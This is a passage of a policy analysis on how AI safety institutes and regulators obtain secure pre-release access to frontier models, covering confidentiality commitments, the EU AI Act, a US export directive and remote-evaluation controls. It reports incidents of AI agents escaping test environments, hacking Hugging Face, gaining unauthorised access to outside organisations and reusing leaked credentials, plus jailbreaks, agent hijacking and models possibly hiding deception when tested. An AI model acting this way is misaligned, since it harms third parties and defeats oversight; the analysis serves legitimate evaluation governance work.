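### The case for going first, and against waiting

American officials justified the request by saying they wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

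This is a reasonable concern. If a new model finds an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals use, every additional tester is another place from which the flaw or the log-in could leak, so the hospitals are safer if somebody fixes the software before more people get the model. AISI's incident in July, when Mythos 5 acted against real people during a test, also shows that a well-funded institute can make serious mistakes. However, officials gave a reason that applied to partners in general and did not single out AISI's security.

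The weakness of the argument is that British hospitals may use the same software. If the developer releases the model as soon as the Americans have finished, British officials have no time to prepare. They will get a turn before release only if the developer delays the launch, for example by two weeks, and a developer with competitors has good reason not to wait.

A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI tested Anthropic's models before release until Mythos 5.1. American reviews may previously have left enough time for British ones, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

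One argument for British testing is that a second team may find weaknesses the first misses. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American team tried only published methods of getting around the safeguards, while the British team also used private ones. Both teams succeeded, but a model that resists every published method might still fail against a private one.

The British government also plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks, according to Butcher. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack infrastructure. Narayan was also preparing to argue that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

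Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from AISI prevents a leak there but leaves the greater risk that the model is stolen from its developer. Britain might then face a stolen model that its own experts had never been allowed to examine.

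The Europeans had a similar practical interest in Mythos, since defenders can use it to look for flaws before attackers do. According to BDM, the June restrictions also revived a European debate about dependence on American AI and the risk of a "kill switch" in Washington. The EU's new evaluation powers apply to developers, so they may not help much if a developer's own government has told it to stop.

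### Has an institute ever passed its access on?

Access has spread within the US government. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests of o1, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. CAISI's newer agreements provide for this kind of help from other agencies. A developer that gives CAISI a model can therefore expect staff from other agencies to see it, including intelligence staff.

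There is no public record of an institute passing its access to another country's institute. The best reason to suspect it has happened is that the American and British institutes said in an April 2024 agreement that they would share model access. They jointly tested Sonnet and o1 within months, and NIST's summaries do not specify whether each institute got its access from the developer.

It seems more likely that the developers dealt with each institute separately. AISI was already testing unreleased systems before the American institute had any agreements with developers, so it had little need to get access through the Americans. AISI has since described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Microsoft also formed a separate partnership with each institute in May 2026.

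In May 2026, AISI made a more modest agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. Its announcement does not mention sharing models.

The evidence that a developer's home government can interrupt access is stronger, but all of it comes from one country. The United States cut off ENISA's access in June by directive and held up AISI's in September by request. There is no record of the British or Chinese government doing the same. Google DeepMind's home government is unclear, because the company works from London but belongs to an American company. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher listed Google DeepMind among the developers whose models AISI got back. If that is correct, Google DeepMind's American ownership mattered more than its location in London.

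The September request was reportedly about sharing models. American testers who had used Mythos 5.1 could in principle have sent AISI a report on its capabilities, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

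## Do legal rules written for information cover access to a model?

If American officials had wanted to send AISI a report on Mythos 5.1, they could have copied a promise that drug regulators already use. It is less clear that this promise would have covered access to the model itself.

FDA's *EMA Europe* reproduces the confidentiality commitment that EMA's executive director signed on 14 September 2010. The FDA signed a matching one the same day. EMA certifies that it has the authority to keep the FDA's non-public information from the public, and that it will not disclose the information publicly without permission. If a court or parliament tries to obtain the information, EMA will tell the FDA and take legal steps to keep it from the public. EMA will also report any change in its laws, policies or procedures that would affect its ability to keep these promises.

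The wording deals with the risk that a journalist in Brussels might use the EU's law on public access to documents to request an FDA inspection report from EMA. The FDA needs to know that EMA can refuse.

### Trying the wording on a model

Suppose AISI and CAISI signed the same text, changing only the names, and CAISI then arranged for AISI to receive a log-in to an unreleased model, a copy of its weights, a transcript of its outputs and a test result.

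| AISI's promise | Log-in | Copy of the weights | Transcript or test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has authority to protect the information from public disclosure | Covers the password, but not what AISI does with the model | Covers the file | Covers a document that CAISI sends |
| It will not publicly disclose the information without permission | Stops AISI posting the password, but not lending it to another agency | Stops AISI publishing the file, but not copying or running it | Works as intended |
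| It will report attempts by courts or parliaments to obtain the information | Works well, because the developer can cancel the log-in | Gives CAISI a warning, but AISI still has the file | Works as intended |
| It will report relevant changes in law or procedure | Probably misses a change to the test computers' internet settings | Probably misses a move to less secure computers | Usually enough |

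The commitment suits transcripts and test results that CAISI sends. It may not apply to those that AISI produces using the log-in, because it covers only information that the other agency has provided. The other agency is also supposed to identify information as non-public when sharing it, which CAISI cannot do for an answer that the model has not yet written.

A copy of the weights is also information, and the commitment expressly covers trade secrets. But AISI could keep its promise not to publish the weights and still copy them onto all its computers, or train the model to be better at hacking. If AISI had a log-in instead, it could keep the password secret and still use the model to look for weaknesses in another government's network.

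The text also has no rules on computer security. AISI would have to tell CAISI if a judge asked for the weights, but not if a hacker stole them. The FDA covers leaks in a separate procedure, which contains its one-day reporting deadline. AISI also would not have to record who used the log-in, disconnect its test computers from the internet or delete the weights when it finished. Regulators exchanging inspection reports had much less need for such rules.

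AISI might not have broken the commitment if a contractor's credentials had let in a group like the one that used Mythos Preview in April, because a private forum is not clearly the public. An agent that attacks strangers during a test might disclose nothing.

Other rules, including Britain's laws on official secrets and computer misuse, would still bind AISI's staff. But Britain enforces those laws, so they are not a promise to CAISI or the developer about how AISI will handle the model.

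### Separate powers in the EU

The EU AI Act avoids part of this problem by creating separate powers for requesting documents and for obtaining access. *Article 91* allows the European Commission to ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires the developer to draw up, and for any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

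The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. To check whether a developer is complying with the Act, the Office can do this only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. To investigate systemic risks, which the most powerful models may pose across the EU, it does not have to request documents first.

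The article mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send queries, and through other technical means "including source code". It does not mention weights, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does, along with the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer cannot comply with a log-in so slow that tests would take months. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

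The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluation, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This could stop the developer from learning the test questions. But without logs, the developer would find it harder to notice someone using stolen Commission credentials, so the Commission would have to watch for that itself.

The Act is stricter about the source code of high-risk AI systems, which include some programs that employers use to choose staff. Under Article 74(13), a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, can see the code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

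Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change Articles 74, 78, 91 or 92. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a new Article 75a gives the AI Office the same power over source code for many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Office can also order companies to provide access to these systems. It may use the information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act, while the drug regulators' 2010 commitment has no such limit. Source code alone would reveal little about what a language model can do, because the program needs the weights to produce an answer.

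#### Passing things to other countries

Article 78 contains the Act's main confidentiality rules. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation also applies these duties to outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their security arrangements.

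These duties fill some of the gaps in the drug regulators' commitment. But they are still mostly about information and data, so they fit a copy of the weights, which an official can delete, better than a log-in, which somebody has to cancel.

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to exchange "confidential information" with regulatory authorities outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. This could exclude the AI institutes most likely to want the information, since AISI is not a regulator and CAISI, like AISI, tests by agreement. Even if EU lawyers read "regulatory authorities" broadly enough to include them, a log-in would let a foreign institute use a developer's product, which goes well beyond receiving information about it. A test report would fit the wording much better.

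#### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has started by requesting documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

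News emerged in October that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the formal answers are also insufficient, the Office will have met the main condition for evaluating the models under Article 92.

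The AI Office has not been publicly reported to have used Article 92 so far. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by negotiation. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Staffing may be another constraint, since Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

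Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The answer could also affect other unreleased models. If the Office can evaluate a model only once it is on the European market, Article 92 will not help the Office find dangers before release.

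### What counts as "appropriate" access?

Developers can also meet their duties under the Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which most of the relevant companies have signed. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but does not define the term, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

The most natural reading is that the access should suit what is being tested. The implementing regulation takes this approach to the Commission's own evaluations, which require access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". For example, someone measuring how well a model can hack needs a version that does not refuse, while someone testing the safeguards needs them switched on.

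Under this reading, a developer and an evaluator could still disagree about how much access is enough. The developer might think black-box queries are sufficient to test for hidden abilities, while the evaluator might want to see the probabilities behind the model's refusals. Neither could point to an agreed standard, since RUSI observes that people don't share an understanding of what "sufficient" or "adequate" access means.

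The AI Office has been asking experts about related questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators should be. The workshop could help decide who gets access, but not how much access they should have.

RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI has no power to punish developers, so it may find it easier to get a log-in from them, but this lack of power could also make it ineligible for confidential information under Article 78.

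### The directive of 12 June

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could also treat access to a model as an export. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped Anthropic look for ways around the model's safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

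Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government did not publish the letter, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. The concern was apparently a jailbreak that could give users access to the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but wanted the law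 to set out a transparent process for doing so.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5. The Commerce Department ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which it sends privately to tell a company that a particular activity needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials often send these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The article calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

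#### Is a query an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

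On either ground, the department had to treat access to a model as something it could control. Suppose an AISI researcher in London types a question into a model running on a server in Virginia. The weights stay in Virginia, and the researcher receives only text. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. On that view, the developer needs no licence for the query.

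The June letter treated remote access itself as a controlled "release", so the developer would need a licence before giving the London researcher a log-in. It would also need one for a British scientist working at CAISI's offices in the United States, because the directive depended on nationality, not location.

The government's approach makes practical sense if the danger is what people can do with the model, since they need only a log-in to use it. But the legal case for it is uncertain. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any such item. Mayer Brown also notes that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that the department lacks this power now, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency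 already claims.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Ending the directive restored access but did not establish whether a query counts as an export.

Because of this uncertainty, a foreign institute can rely less on getting a log-in than on getting a report. A control on access should not stop the institute from receiving a report on a model's abilities, though separate controls might cover some of the technical details. If the department did require a licence for access, promising confidentiality would not exempt the institute.

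Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. A foreign institute and a developer could then check whether they need a licence before planning a test. If the department uses a private letter instead, they may find out only when access is cut off.

### A side agreement or a new instrument?

The simplest solution would be to add a side agreement about access to an existing confidentiality commitment. Two institutes could agree that everything AISI obtains through a log-in is confidential, that it may use the model only for testing, and that it must report a theft within a day. They could also ban copying and set rules for computer security. Officials already understand the existing commitment, so they might agree on a few extra pages before the next model comes out.

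In 2017, drug regulators similarly added a further commitment that limited both the use and the disclosure of factory trade secrets. The EU's implementing regulation also adds detailed access rules to a law whose confidentiality duties mostly cover information.

But an agreement between two institutes leaves out the developer. The FDA already has the inspection reports it sends to EMA and can share them under its own rules. CAISI does not own the models it tests, and the developer can cancel CAISI's log-in. A side agreement would therefore have to include the developer or depend on a separate contract with the developer. The developer's home government may also need to approve the access, since the June directive cut off foreign users regardless of their agreements with Anthropic.

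This is a good reason to write a separate instrument for access, which the developer and both governments would accept before a test begins. It could specify who may use the model, what happens if an agent causes damage, and when a government may interrupt the work. RUSI makes a related argument for a common industry standard. If each developer negotiates alone, a government can pressure one company at a time. An agreed standard would give companies a stronger basis for resisting.

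A common standard could take a long time to negotiate, and officials might choose terms that suit today's models but not the next ones. The institutes have little reason to wait for one before sharing transcripts and test results, because a side agreement can fix the main problem by extending confidentiality to material that the institute produces itself. A side agreement could also work for a log-in if the developer signs it and its home government consents, though by then the institutes would have negotiated most of a new instrument. Even a well-written promise is much weaker protection for a copy of the weights, because neither institute can cancel a leaked copy.

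## How can an institute query a secret model without exposing the model or its own tests?

The developer of a secret model does not want strangers using it or collecting its answers, and an institute that queries the model may not want the developer to read its questions.

### A remote evaluation from start to finish

Suppose AISI has 20 working days to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. Hurel and colleagues list security controls for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues suggest others that auditors in other industries already use. Together, these controls cover most of what such a test would need.

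AISI and the developer first agree which staff will take part, and screen them. Hurel and colleagues also propose assessing the security of the evaluator's organisation before anyone gets access. Vetting reduces the risk that a dishonest or careless tester will leak information, but it takes time before a launch and fixes the team in advance. For example, if the model does something odd to a simulated power station, AISI's power station expert cannot query the model herself unless she has already been approved.

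Each approved tester then gets a personal account that opens only what the test requires. Logging in requires a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. The key requirement might not have kept out the group that used Mythos Preview in April, because the person with the credentials reportedly belonged to the group and could have used their own key. Hardware keys are also awkward for automated tests that run unattended overnight.

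The account connects to a dedicated endpoint, an address on the developer's servers that offers only the version of the model this test needs. If the endpoint also accepts connections only from AISI's machines, an outsider can't reach the model by guessing the address, as the Mythos group did. The version for a hacking test might have its cybersecurity filters off and its biology filters on. That limits what a thief could do with it, but testers who find a worrying biological ability would have to ask the developer for another endpoint.

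A cap on output tokens makes it harder to collect enough answers for distillation, but it also limits testing. Suppose the cap is 50 million tokens and one attempt at a hacking task takes 100,000. AISI can then make 500 attempts, or 25 at each of 20 tasks. If the model has a 2 percent chance of success at each attempt, AISI's chance of seeing it succeed at least once at a given task is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 percent. A cap ten times as high would raise this to 99 percent, but would also give a thief ten times as much text to train on.

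During the test, logs record who connected, when, and what they did. The logs can help the developer spot a stolen account or a tester collecting answers for a rival, but they also contain AISI's questions. AISI keeps its own transcripts as evidence for its findings, so it needs rules on how staff store and send them. Hurel and colleagues propose that the contract forbid evaluators from logging data for distillation.

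The two sides also need to agree when to stop a test and how quickly to report trouble. In the July incident, AISI contained its agents on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). The FDA gives its foreign partners one day to report a suspected leak, though AISI may have needed the six days to work out what had happened. One of AISI's agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view. In a separate test by Irregular, a security company, a made-up target shared its name with a real website, and a misconfigured test environment let the model attack the real site. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how testers isolate them and handle credentials, and when to allow internet access.

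The account expires automatically after the 20 days, so nobody can use a forgotten log-in to reach the model later. However, AISI also cannot follow up a strange result from the last afternoon. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication depends on continued access to the same version of the model. Finally, AISI deletes the data it has agreed to destroy. This limits what a later break-in can expose, but nobody can use deleted transcripts to settle a dispute about a finding, and the developer cannot be sure that every copy is gone.

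### Three levels of access

The endpoint can return more than text, and the developer can supply documents alongside it. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice. Each level combines the depth of access, the amount of information and the time allowed, and adds to the level before it.

| Level | What evaluators get | What it helps them find | What it exposes | When it might suit |
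|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Queries to the model, to snapshots from its training and to a version that does not refuse; its written reasoning; the ability to switch safety filters off; at least 20 working days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and whether a poor result comes from refusal or inability | The model's abilities, its reasoning and ways around its safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
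| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | Further training on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; control over how the model picks tokens; the filters' responses; at least 20 working days | Abilities that prompting misses, with more precise estimates | Details of the model's design, and training data that removes its safeguards | A large jump in ability |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | The model's internal values, which evaluators can change; direct access to the filters; full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance | Possibly parts of the weights, as well as the developer's methods | A release decision that depends on the results |

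Token probabilities can save a lot of queries. Suppose testers want to know how often the model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" instead of a refusal. If it does this once in 1,000 replies, they might need several thousand replies to estimate the rate. With AL2 they could read the probability from a single query, although they would still need to check whether the rest of the answer was useful.

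Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now with existing safeguards, but they call AL3 experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Developers often allow much less time than the table suggests. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In that time, testers mostly have to use tools they already have, and may be unable to fix a test that doesn't work. Deeper access can partly make up for the short time, because testers can use token probabilities to get a reliable estimate from fewer attempts, but the more complicated methods take time themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) found that pre-release testing rarely started more than a few weeks before launch.

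### Are the model's answers enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that testers cannot rigorously judge a model from its outputs alone. A model accepts so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular eight-digit number. Testers who try 500 numbers at random have a one in 200,000 chance of finding it.

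Casper and colleagues also objected that testers who see only outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a request fails, the testers may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With access to the model's internals, testers can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the safeguards, or train the model further to bring out a dormant ability.

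*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that testers need at least black-box access. Querying a model gives direct evidence of how it behaves, works whatever its internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when testers need more, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues argued, since they also wanted queries but did not think they were enough.

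Later tests have shown that people can find serious security flaws without access to the weights. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, and it later attacked the released version. It first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

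AISI worked more closely with OpenAI. From May to August 2025, it tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off selected protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts, which might otherwise have locked the testers out.

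AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response. By the end, finding a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

This partly answers the complaint about separate components, because testers who can switch off a filter can see what the model does without it. But AISI had far more access than an ordinary customer, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the extra access. The case supports Casper and colleagues' view that plain queries are insufficient. It also suggests that a developer can make up for much of that shortfall without exposing its weights.

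Queries are still a weak way to detect what a model hides. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might be partly due to its awareness that it was being tested. They also cite experiments on open models in which changing the models' internals revealed abilities that prompting had missed, but nobody outside the developers had confirmed this on a leading closed model.

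### Hiding the questions from the developer

A developer has a good reason to keep logs of more than one conversation, because questions that could each be innocent may together point to an attack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. To catch such patterns, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, though it expected the rule to be unpopular.

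An institute has good reasons not to expose its questions. They may be classified, or may reveal which pathogen or weapon its government is worried about. Even an ordinary question loses its value if it ends up in the next model's training data, because that model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out.

The developer's servers have to decrypt a question before the model can answer it, so encrypting the connection does not hide the institute's questions from the developer. Unless the model runs in a secure enclave, the institute has to trust the developer not to store the questions or let its staff see them.

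#### Keeping no logs

The simplest remedy is for the developer to delete everything once the model has answered. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators of GPT-5 received "zero-data retention where needed". Under the commercial version, OpenAI does not keep prompts or answers after processing them, and its staff cannot review them.

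The institute's questions are safer, but the developer loses its record of what users asked. If AISI discovers in October that someone used a stolen account in September, OpenAI cannot look up what the thief asked the model. Automated filters can still check each request, but they could miss an attack spread over several conversations.

#### Letting someone else hold the logs

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Software looks for signs of misuse across related conversations. If it finds any, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity.

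Anthropic has been introducing a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets organisations save monitoring data to cloud storage they control. Customers can also hold the encryption keys and have only software review the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

These systems suit a bank better than an AI institute. A bank's staff should rarely ask a model to break into a network, so an alert is a useful sign of misuse. AISI's testers would make such requests routinely, so alerts would not help the developer notice a real attack. AISI would also hold the evidence about its own staff, so a dishonest administrator might be able to delete it.

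An independent custodian could hold the encrypted logs instead, and open them only if both sides agreed or an incident met conditions they had set beforehand. This would protect the evidence better, but both sides would have to vet another organisation, and attackers would have another target.

#### Counting the traffic

A developer can also monitor how much an account uses the model without reading the queries. An allowance of 50 million output tokens over 20 working days averages 2.5 million a day. An alarm set at 5 million tokens a day would catch someone who tried to use most of the allowance over a weekend. It would miss an intruder who used 50,000 tokens a day, which is 2 percent of the average.

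The alarm might also go off falsely, because automated tests produce traffic in bursts. AISI could warn the developer before a large run without describing the questions. The developer could also store a short fingerprint of each prompt, to check whether a tester was repeating the same tasks or sending thousands of different questions, as someone distilling the model might. But anyone who guessed a question exactly could use the stored fingerprint to confirm the guess.

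#### Holding back part of the test

AISI can check whether its questions have leaked by holding some back at first. Suppose it has 100 hacking tasks and tests a model in spring on 60 of them, chosen at random. In autumn it gives all 100 to the developer's next model, which solves 48 of the 60 old tasks (80 percent) but only 20 of the 40 that were held back (50 percent). That gap is too large to put down to luck, so AISI would suspect that the old tasks had reached the training data.

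This works even if the developer breaks its promises, but only after the damage is done, and it doesn't protect a classified question. It also makes the spring test less precise, because AISI uses fewer tasks. After the autumn test, AISI has used up its reserve and has to write new tasks.

These remedies can be combined. The developer could count traffic throughout while a custodian held the sealed logs, and AISI could keep some questions in reserve in case either measure failed. AISI would still need more than a promise to protect its most sensitive questions.

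CAISI and OpenMined are studying how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for computing on data its owners do not want to share, and it signed the research agreement with CAISI in March 2026. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Department of Commerce.

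### Who may see the answers?

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The contracts define OpenAI's confidential information to include the outputs of its unreleased models and any work the evaluator produces with them. The evaluator may use this information only to do the job and needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The drug regulators' commitment has no equivalent terms for the material an institute produces itself or for how it uses a model.

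They also give the developer a lot of control. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. But an evaluator with an embarrassing finding still needs permission to publish it. The definition of an unreleased model includes snapshots, so findings about an early version might remain confidential after the finished model goes on sale.

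The extracts come from agreements with suppliers, and the terms that AISI and CAISI accepted may differ. If AISI accepted the same terms, it would need OpenAI's consent to send a transcript to its Australian counterpart. The institutes would therefore need to agree on the rules for onward sharing before the test, even if they planned to exchange only a report.

### What a permitted tester can still do

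Suppose one of AISI's approved testers asks the unrestricted model how to break into a real hospital's network. She has passed the vetting, has her hardware key, and is using the right endpoint. A working attack might take 5,000 tokens, or 0.01 percent of the allowance, which would not trigger the traffic alarm. She would still have the answer even if the developer cancelled her account afterwards.

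Charnock and colleagues recommend separating duties, so that no single person controls every step. AISI could have one tester write the prompts and another approve them before they reach the model. This would make it harder for one person to misuse the model, but it would also slow down follow-up questions, which are a main reason for wanting access.

A second signature would not help if the government itself wanted to use the model against a foreign network. The contract could forbid this, but an attack on a real network may look much like an attack on a simulated one, and the developer might only be able to tell them apart by reading the prompts. If the institute has hidden its prompts because they are classified, the developer may never find out.

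## How can evaluators examine weights without being able to copy them?

Even with a well-protected log-in, evaluators see only what the developer's servers send back, and some tests require examining the model's internals while it runs. The simplest way to allow this is to give the institute a copy of the weights, but the institute would then have the product permanently. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret. They write that evaluators who get to work on weights tend to have close ties to the developer, and may be its employees.

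### Which tests need the internals?

Suppose an institute suspects that a model is deliberately giving wrong answers about biology. Testers may not be able to tell from its answers alone. If they can also record the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, they can train a small program called a probe to look for a pattern that accompanies deliberate mistakes.

Testers can find wording that breaks a safeguard by using gradients, which measure how much each small change to a prompt would shift the answer. Many large models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and testers can also check which ones a dangerous question uses.

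Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights to examine them. The measuring program has to run on the machine that holds the weights, but the evaluators need only its measurements.

Those measurements can be large, however. If a model has 100 layers with 10,000 activations each, and each activation takes two bytes, a single token produces 2 megabytes of data. Fifty million tokens produce 100 terabytes, which, as with token scores, is more than enough to hide a copy of the weights. A probe's yes-or-no verdict on each question takes up almost no space, so the developer can allow deep tests fairly safely if the analysis runs where the weights are stored and only a short result leaves.

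### Where could the weights stay?

The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and invite evaluators to its premises. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, rooms for reading documents on site, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' own devices. The evaluators could in principle run any test that the developer's researchers can run, including further training. But the developer can read the evaluators' questions, and the evaluators depend on the developer to load the right model.

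A visit of this kind took place in the summer of 2026, though its purpose was to investigate an incident. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. They worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts and reconstructed a message board that the agents had used. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so they could not investigate that even on site.

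Visits also take a lot of staff time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need technical systems that work at scale, along with simpler procedures.

A government can instead hold the weights in a facility cut off from the internet. Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running o3 for research on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium.

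This shows that a developer will sometimes put its weights on a government's machine. But OpenAI had already released o3 to the public, so a leak would have harmed it less than a leak of an unreleased model. The laboratory also wanted to use the model rather than test it. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments, but NIST's announcement does not specify who holds the weights during such tests.

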